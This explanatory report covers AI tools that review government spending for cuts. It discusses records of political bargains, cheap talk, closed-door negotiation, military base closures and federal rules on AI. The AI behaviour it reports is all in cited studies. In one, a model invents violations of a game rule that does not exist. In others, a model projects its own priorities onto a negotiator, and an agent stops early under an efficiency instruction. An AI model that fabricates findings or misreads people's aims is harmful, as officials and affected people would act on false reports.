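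Five runs of each kind on one task provide very little evidence. Even if the wording made no difference, all three failures in the ten runs would fall in the same group of five about one time in six. The explanation is still plausible, and it is directly relevant to budget reviews. The agent could have found the information, but the instruction gave it a reason to stop before it did. Weinberger and Hozez recommend that efficiency instructions still require an agent to check the surrounding files when a task is ambiguous. The VA tool could not have followed that advice, because its program showed the model only the start of each document.

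### Reading a negotiation

A reviewer might be luckier and have a full transcript of the bargaining. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell from a conversation what each side wants. Models from two families negotiated in pairs, completing 160 negotiations across 40 invented scenarios, such as a job offer or a supply contract. Each scenario had five issues with five possible settings each, giving 3,125 possible deals. Each side had a private table of the points it would get from each setting, so the researchers could calculate exactly how good every deal was.

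The agents reached agreement 96 percent of the time, but only 0.7 percent of the deals, or one out of 154, were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal could have made one side better off without hurting the other. A deal can miss this standard narrowly, but the average deal left the two sides with about a fifth fewer points than they could have gained together.

In every scenario, both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but the agents failed to choose it in 76.6 percent of their deals. Deals drawn at random from those both sides would accept did about as well on this issue and were Pareto optimal about as often, although the agents' deals were worth somewhat more in total. Allowing the agents to mislead each other made little difference, so dishonesty does not explain most of the loss.

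The researchers then had a model infer what each side wanted from the finished transcripts. It identified a negotiator's top priority about half the time, compared with 20 percent for a random guess, and its confidence was almost as high when it was wrong as when it was right. Addressing the model as one of the negotiators rather than as an outsider did not improve its performance.

The model's answers also depended on its own points table. The researchers gave it the same transcript with two different tables. It identified the negotiator's top priority 67 percent of the time when its table matched the negotiator's, and 52 percent of the time when its table was opposed. The model seems to have projected its own priorities onto the negotiator. An AI reviewer told to save money could make the same kind of mistake by treating a bill's cost as a legislator's main concern when the legislator cared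 mostly about a bridge. But a general instruction is different from a points table, so the effect might be weaker or absent.

The study is also limited because a single model did all the reading, the scenarios were artificial, and every negotiation had only two sides. Congressional bargains usually involve more people, and some of the important conversations leave no transcript.

### Inventing a purpose

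A reviewer that looks hard for a hidden reason may also find one that isn't there. In *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), a model read records of a simple game and was told that they showed failures for it to fix. The model invented violations of a rule the game did not have. It apparently borrowed the rule from familiar board games, in which players may not move to an occupied square or repeat a position too often.

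The invented rule appeared only when the records contained a pattern resembling a known rule, the description of the game allowed for unstated rules, and the instruction presupposed that something had gone wrong. When the researchers removed any one of these conditions, the rule disappeared from every run.

A search for hidden compromises could easily meet all three conditions. Models have read a great deal about pork-barrel politics, nobody can certify that a budget contains no unstated deals, and a prompt that asks which bargain an item served presupposes that there was one. An agency that wanted to keep a useless contract could cite an invented bargain to defend it. The experiment suggests asking whether there is evidence of a bargain, and accepting "no" as an answer. Testing the AI on known simple mistakes, such as payments for unused software licenses, would also show how often it invents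 a reason to keep them.

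## Recording bargains so that an automated reviewer can respect or reopen them

An AI that has to guess why an arrangement exists can overlook a real bargain or invent one. It would do better with a record from the people who made the deal. The Pacific dock agreement of 1960 came close to such a record, but most political bargains leave no comparable record.

### What a record would contain

To judge a cut, a reviewer would need to know who made the bargain, what each party gave, what the item secures, when the bargain lapses and who must agree to a change. The sample record below describes an imaginary state.

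| Entry | Sample record (invented) |
|---|---|
| Item | Records center in the eastern counties, $4 million a year |
| Apparent waste | $1.5 million a year, because the archive in the capital could do the same work for $2.5 million |
| Parties | The governor's office and three eastern legislators |
| What each gave | The governor's office agreed to fund the center, and the legislators agreed to vote for the state's water program |
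| What the item secures | Three votes at each yearly renewal of the program, which is worth a net $20 million a year and last passed by 51 votes to 49 |
| When it lapses | June 30, 2029, after the last renewal |
| Who must agree to a change | The governor's office and all three legislators |

A reviewer that saw only the first two lines would recommend closing the center. The rest of the record shows that if the three legislators changed sides, the water program would lose by 48 votes to 52. Closing the center would save $1.5 million this year, which is 7.5 percent of the $20 million that losing the vote would forfeit, so closing it is worthwhile this year only if the chance of the legislators switching is below 7.5 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, closing the center saves $1.5 million and loses $10 million on average.

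Changing one entry could reverse the decision. If the program had passed by 60 votes to 40, it would survive the loss of three votes, and the main harm from closing the center would be that legislators trusted the governor's office less. After June 2029 there is no vote left to secure, so the reviewer can recommend closing the center without asking anyone. The end date may be the most useful entry on the form, because a bargain without one can continue long after the reason for it is gone.

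The last entry lets a reviewer reopen the bargain. The eastern legislators may care about the center's jobs but hardly at all about its records. If the state needs a new call center anyway, putting it in the eastern counties might satisfy them and save the $1.5 million.

A record like this is evidence that people made a deal, but the deal may still have been unfair. Taxpayers in the rest of the state pay most of the extra $1.5 million, and nobody consulted them. A good form would have a line for listing such people, because the parties to the deal have no reason to mention them.

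### Four ways to use a record

The simplest way to use a recorded bargain is as a fixed constraint that would bar the reviewer from recommending cuts to the center before June 2029. Legislators could rely on that, and the reviewer would not have to estimate anyone's intentions. But the constraint would still protect the center even if its extra cost rose to $25 million a year, which is more than the water program is worth.

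Adding a price for breaking the bargain to the reviewer's objective avoids this problem. The operator adds the expected loss of the water program to the cost of closing the center, so the reviewer keeps the center when it wastes $1.5 million and closes it when it wastes $25 million. This corrects the proxy objective, which valued the legislators' votes at zero. But somebody has to estimate the chance of losing those votes, and the legislators who want the center know the most about it. The price should also include the damage to other bargains, because people will accept fewer promises if a reviewer breaks them whenever keeping them costs more.

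Under a duty to consult, the reviewer can flag the center but must consult both parties before recommending a cut. Consulting them might reveal that one of the legislators has retired, or that all three would accept something cheaper. It also takes time and gives each party a chance to stall, so the rule would need a deadline, such as 60 days to reply.

The reviewer could also recommend a trial cut. IT staff who find a server nobody recognizes sometimes switch it off and wait for complaints, which they call a scream test. This works well for idle equipment but badly for the records center, because closing it for even a month breaks the promise. Switching off a backup system might draw no complaints for years, until something else fails. Some cuts are also hard to reverse, as the Department of Veterans Affairs found after its contractors had laid off staff.

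| Use of the record | Before June 2029, $1.5 million wasted | Before June 2029, $25 million wasted | After June 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed constraint | Keep | Keep | Close |
| Price in the objective | Keep | Close | Close |
| Duty to consult | Ask, then probably keep | Ask, then probably renegotiate | Close |
| Trial cut | Close for a month and risk the vote | Close for a month and risk the vote | Close for a month, then permanently |

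Consulting seems the best default for a recorded bargain, because it is the only one of these methods that can produce a better deal. A government could combine it with the others by treating bargains written into law as fixed, using a rough price to decide which of the rest are worth asking about, and saving trial cuts for items with no record.

### When every manager claims a compromise

Once a record of a bargain can save an item, every manager with an item to defend has a reason to write one. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such statements can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things.

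Suppose a program needs between $0 and $100 million a year, with every amount equally likely, and only its manager knows the amount. The reviewer wants to fund exactly that amount, but the manager wants $10 million more. If the reviewer believed every figure the manager reported, the manager would always add $10 million, so the reviewer cannot rely on exact figures.

The manager can still make a vaguer statement that the reviewer has reason to believe. If the need is below $30 million, the manager calls it small and gets $15 million, the average for that range. If it is above $30 million, the manager calls it large and gets $65 million. A manager whose program needs exactly $30 million wants $40 million, which is $25 million away from both amounts. Every other manager gets closer to the amount they want by telling the truth. The more a manager wants beyond what the program needs, the lower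 the dividing line has to be. Once that excess reaches $25 million, the reviewer can learn nothing from what the manager claims.

A label that only protects an item is even less informative, because the item's manager wants to keep it whether or not it secures a vote. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT that cheap talk conveys nothing when the speaker always wants the same answer. If 10 of 100 items that look wasteful secure a vote, but managers label all 100 as compromises, the labels don't help the reviewer identify those 10.

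Rationing the labels would help a little. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller gains equally from selling either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better, and his advice raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. An office that could protect only 3 of its 20 items would likewise have to choose among them. But it would choose the items it most wanted to keep, and some of those could be captured benefits.

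Charging for labels has the same weakness. In the three-legislator example, the second legislator values the local project at 3 whether the threat to vote no is real or a bluff. A fee of 1 would therefore not deter a bluff, though it would deter people who hardly care about their projects.

Making claims checkable would be more useful. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik describes cheap talk as one extreme. At the other extreme, people can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify what they disclose. Kartik studies the cases in between, where people can lie but face a penalty for it.

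A government could make claims about bargains easier to check by accepting only records that the parties signed before the vote, when nobody knew which items a future reviewer would question. It could also penalize false statements, and a reviewer could compare the record with what happened later. If the eastern legislators had voted against the water program since 2027, the state would have no reason to keep paying for their support.

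The reviewer could also ask each party separately. Wolitzky describes models in which a decision-maker gets honest advice from two advisers by choosing something both dislike whenever they disagree. He notes, though, that the necessary assumptions may be unrealistic. The governor's office might well expose a false claim, since it would prefer to spend the money elsewhere. But two legislators with useless projects could vouch for each other at the taxpayers' expense.

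None of this would expose a successful bluff, because a signed memo can show that the governor's office made a concession to win three votes, but not that it needed to. Bargains made before the register existed would also be a problem, because they would have no memo from the time. The legislature could allow a year to register them, but false claims would be hardest to detect in that year.

### Bargains that depend on privacy

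Honest negotiators may also refuse to write their deals down. Mark Warren and Jane Mansbridge review the evidence on closed-door bargaining in a chapter of *Negotiating Agreement in Politics*, edited by Mansbridge and Martin (2013). One study of the Swiss parliament found that members showed signs of listening to one another far more often in closed sessions than in open ones. Another study found that lobbyists made more self-interested arguments in public letters to regulators than in private ones, probably because they expected the groups they represented to read the public letters.

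Several U.S. senators complained that opening committee meetings to the public in the 1970s had made it harder to make concessions. The labor researchers Richard Walton and Robert McKersie warned in 1965 that even a stenographer could discourage negotiators from trying out tentative ideas. An AI that transcribed every meeting for a later reviewer might have the same effect.

*Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), by the political scientist David Stasavage, uses a formal model to compare public and private bargaining. Voters often cannot tell whether their representative shares their interests. In public, a representative can reassure them by refusing to compromise, even when a compromise would serve the voters better. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, by the economists John Fingleton and Michael Raith, models a related problem, in which people do not know how skilled their negotiators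 are. In this model, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when the people they represent can watch.

Warren and Mansbridge consider the evidence that privacy improves deliberation nearly indisputable. That may be too strong, because much of the evidence concerns how politely or openly people talk, and better conversation does not always lead to better laws. Legislators may also meet privately mainly when they already expect to agree. But the studies and the models both suggest that privacy helps, so a rule that published every trade immediately would probably prevent some useful ones.

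The democratic case for openness is also strong. Citizens need information to judge their representatives, and closed meetings make it easier for powerful groups to get favors. People may also want their representative to argue for their views, which they cannot confirm if the debate is private. According to Stasavage, demands for openness in Britain and the United States grew when people feared that their representatives were biased.

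Mansbridge and Martin's volume distinguishes between publishing the process and publishing the reasons for the result. One experiment found that opening the process added little to people's acceptance of a decision beyond what a published explanation achieved. Warren and Mansbridge therefore propose that negotiators could often meet in private if the affected interests are fairly represented and the public gets a full explanation afterward. They accept that the published reasons need not be the ones the negotiators acted on. Such an explanation is nearly useless to a reviewer looking for a bargain, as the published justifications for earmarks already are.

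The chapter also discusses releasing records after a delay, which it suggests may need to last as long as the negotiators' political careers. The sample bargain lapses in 2029, so a record released that late would interest only historians. A sealed record might work better. An auditor outside the executive branch could hold the full text, while the AI reviewer would learn only that the center had a current record and whom to contact. The parties would have to trust the auditor, and a leak or court order could still expose them. Taxpayers would also be unable to object to the deal until somebody opened the record.

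Warren and Mansbridge tentatively suggest five tests for an acceptable side payment. It should be public, bring benefits that justify its cost, be justifiable to the people who pay for it, be necessary for the agreement, and form part of a fair compromise. If an automated reviewer applied these tests strictly, it would cut the local project in the three-legislator example and the bill would fail. Warren and Mansbridge also acknowledge that payments with no justification of their own may sometimes be necessary for a larger good, so the tests would work better as questions for a human reviewer than as rules for an automated one.

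### What a form leaves out

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott warned that governments simplify things to make them legible. His first example is German forestry in the 18th and 19th centuries. Officials who wanted to measure and predict timber income replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-aged trees of one species. The first crop did well, but later ones grew poorly because the new forests lacked much of what had kept the soil healthy. Villagers also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which had never appeared in the officials' tables.

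The sample form has a similar weakness. It suits a trade with known parties and a definite end, but many political bargains are looser. A legislator may support a colleague's project because the colleague has helped for ten years and will probably help again. If the form requires an end date, someone will make one up, and the reviewer will act on that date. Writing a favor down may also change it, because a colleague who would have helped whenever asked may now deliver only the three votes on the form.

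Scott thought governments needed simplification, since they also use legible records to provide welfare. Language models may reduce the problem, because they can read a paragraph of explanation that would not fit into a table. But the reviewer still has to turn that paragraph into a decision to keep or cut, which will lose some of the detail.

### Closing military bases without recording the bargains

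The United States found a way to close military bases without needing a record of each bargain. A base brings jobs to its district, so members of Congress fight hard to keep it. A 1977 law required advance notice and environmental studies, which let them slow closures. The Defense Department then closed hardly any major bases for about a decade.

An independent commission drew up a list of military bases to close in 1988, and a 1990 law set the procedure for later rounds. The Defense Department compared its bases using published criteria, chiefly military value, and sent proposals to the commission. The commission held hearings, visited bases and revised the list. The president could accept or reject the list only as a whole, and an accepted list took effect unless Congress voted within 45 days to reject all of it.

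A small example shows why a single list helps. Suppose ten districts each have a base. Closing one saves $10 million, which all ten districts share equally, but costs its own district $6 million. That district ends up $5 million worse off, while each of the others gains $1 million. If all ten districts' members fear their own base could be next, they may agree to protect one another's, and no base closes.

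Now suppose a commission lists three bases for closure. The seven members whose bases are safe gain $3 million each for their districts, while the other three districts lose $3 million each, so the list survives by seven votes to three. Nobody can trade a vote to save a single base, because Congress cannot change the list. If the government also gives each of the three losing districts $5 million in aid, each of the ten districts pays $1.5 million toward it. The seven districts then gain $1.5 million each, and the other three gain $0.5 million each.

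The commission did not have to know which bases had been opened or kept open as political favors. Its lists probably ended some old bargains, but Congress had accepted the procedure before anyone knew whose bases would close, so it was harder for a member to claim that a colleague had cheated.

The base-closure rounds of 1988, 1991, 1993 and 1995 closed 97 major bases. GAO reported in 2005 that the Defense Department expected the closures to keep saving about $7 billion a year. The government helped affected towns plan for new uses, gave or sold them land, and paid for retraining. By 2005, new jobs on the former bases had replaced about 85 percent of the civilian defense jobs lost there, though they did not necessarily go to the same people or pay as well.

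The 2005 round was the largest and most expensive. Government Executive's *Review questions Pentagon's base closure cost savings estimates* (2005) reports that GAO found the department's selection process "logical, reasoned and well-documented" but doubted some of its savings. According to GAO (2005), the department sent the commission 222 recommendations. The commission approved 182. The table combines those early figures with later ones from GAO and from *Some Big BRAC Increases*, in the construction-industry magazine ENR.

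| 2005 round | Department's proposal | Commission's estimate | Estimate in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time cost | Over $24 billion | $21 billion | $35.1 billion |
| Yearly savings | $5.5 billion | $4.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Net savings over 20 years | Nearly $50 billion | $35.6 billion | $9.9 billion |

Most of the extra cost came from construction, which rose from $13.2 billion to $24.5 billion. GAO found that the department's cost model was reasonable for comparing options, but that officials had often left out buildings and equipment that the moves would require. A more advanced model given the same incomplete information would have produced similar errors.

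Even the final figure for yearly savings may be too high. GAO's *Military Base Realignments And Closures* (2007) objected that 46 percent of the yearly savings the department then projected came from military jobs whose holders would move to other posts, so the armed forces would not shrink. By 2011, GAO expected 75 of the 182 recommendations to cost more than they saved over 20 years. Some of these may still have been worthwhile, because the round was also meant to reorganize the armed forces. Government Executive's *BRAC Savings Estimates Were Flawed, Report Says* (2013) reports that the round closed 24 major bases, reorganized 24 and eliminated about 12,000 civilian jobs, but that the department could not document the extent of some of its reductions.

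The procedure therefore worked better for getting closures through Congress than for predicting their savings. A single list can also get bad cuts approved along with good ones. GAO later advised the department to stop bundling separate moves into one recommendation because this made their costs harder to see.

The procedure also depends on a bargain among members, who give up the power to rescue their own bases on the understanding that others will do the same. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the commission's list but backed plans to keep thousands of jobs at two of the bases, in California and Texas, by turning the work over to private companies. Many in Congress saw this as a way around the list, and the next round did not come for ten years. After the 2005 round saved less than expected, Congress repeatedly refused the department's requests for another.

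An AI reviewer could write the first draft of such a list, and public hearings would let people defend a hidden compromise without having registered it in advance. The method suits items that serve a common purpose, as bases do. A fair list of hospital contracts, humanities grants and farm programs would be much harder to draw up, because no single measure could apply to all of them as military value does to bases.

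### Rules on AI-assisted cuts

No record or hearing will help if an agency can act on an AI's list without consulting anyone. The main federal rules come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issued a memo on agencies' use of AI in April 2025, shortly after DOGE reviewed the VA contracts and humanities grants.

The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, safety or access to government programs. Having a person approve the decision does not exempt the AI. Agencies had a year to comply. They must test the system, write an assessment of its purpose, costs and likely effects, and have someone who did not develop the system review the assessment. They must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human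 review and a chance to appeal.

OMB lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The list includes decisions about benefits and about firing federal employees, but not about canceling contracts or grants. An agency could still conclude that a tool for cutting grants fits the general definition of high-impact, because a grantee could lose access to a program. The agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, though the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns that federal AI rules could become fragmented and protect people unevenly.

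Testing of this kind would probably have caught some of the VA tool's errors, such as its inflated contract values. It would be less likely to protect a hidden compromise, because the required assessment does not cover whether a cut would break an agreement. A legislator who traded a vote for a project might also have no right to appeal, since appeals are for individuals the decision affects.

Other rules sometimes require an agency to give reasons, whether or not it used AI. Under the government-wide grant rules in force in 2025, an agency that ended a grant had to send the recipient a written notice with its reasons. But an agency that ends a contract for its own convenience generally does not have to explain why. Since the humanities ruling, officials have to expect that a court will treat an AI's reasons as the government's own.

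Much depends on how an agency classifies its AI. The grant-review tool at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, for example, might not count as high-impact if it only collected invoices, but it probably would if officials relied on its output to withhold money. FedScoop found in September 2026 that the department's public lists of AI uses did not include the tool, though a source there said an update was underway. None of the dozens of housing groups it contacted knew about the plan. Experts also worried that small grantees could not afford to contest the tool's errors.

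Human review costs the government money too. Rudolf Rojas, an information-technology official at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person involved in AI tasks was "untenable" after staff cuts. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously, but that an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection wanted people to stay involved.

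Rojas was talking about AI work in general, and checking proposed cuts is a much smaller job. If an AI flags 1,000 contracts, one employee spending two hours on each can check them all in about a year. That is a small expense if the contracts are worth millions of dollars each. It may be harder to find someone who knows why each contract exists, especially if the agency has already laid off the people who arranged it.
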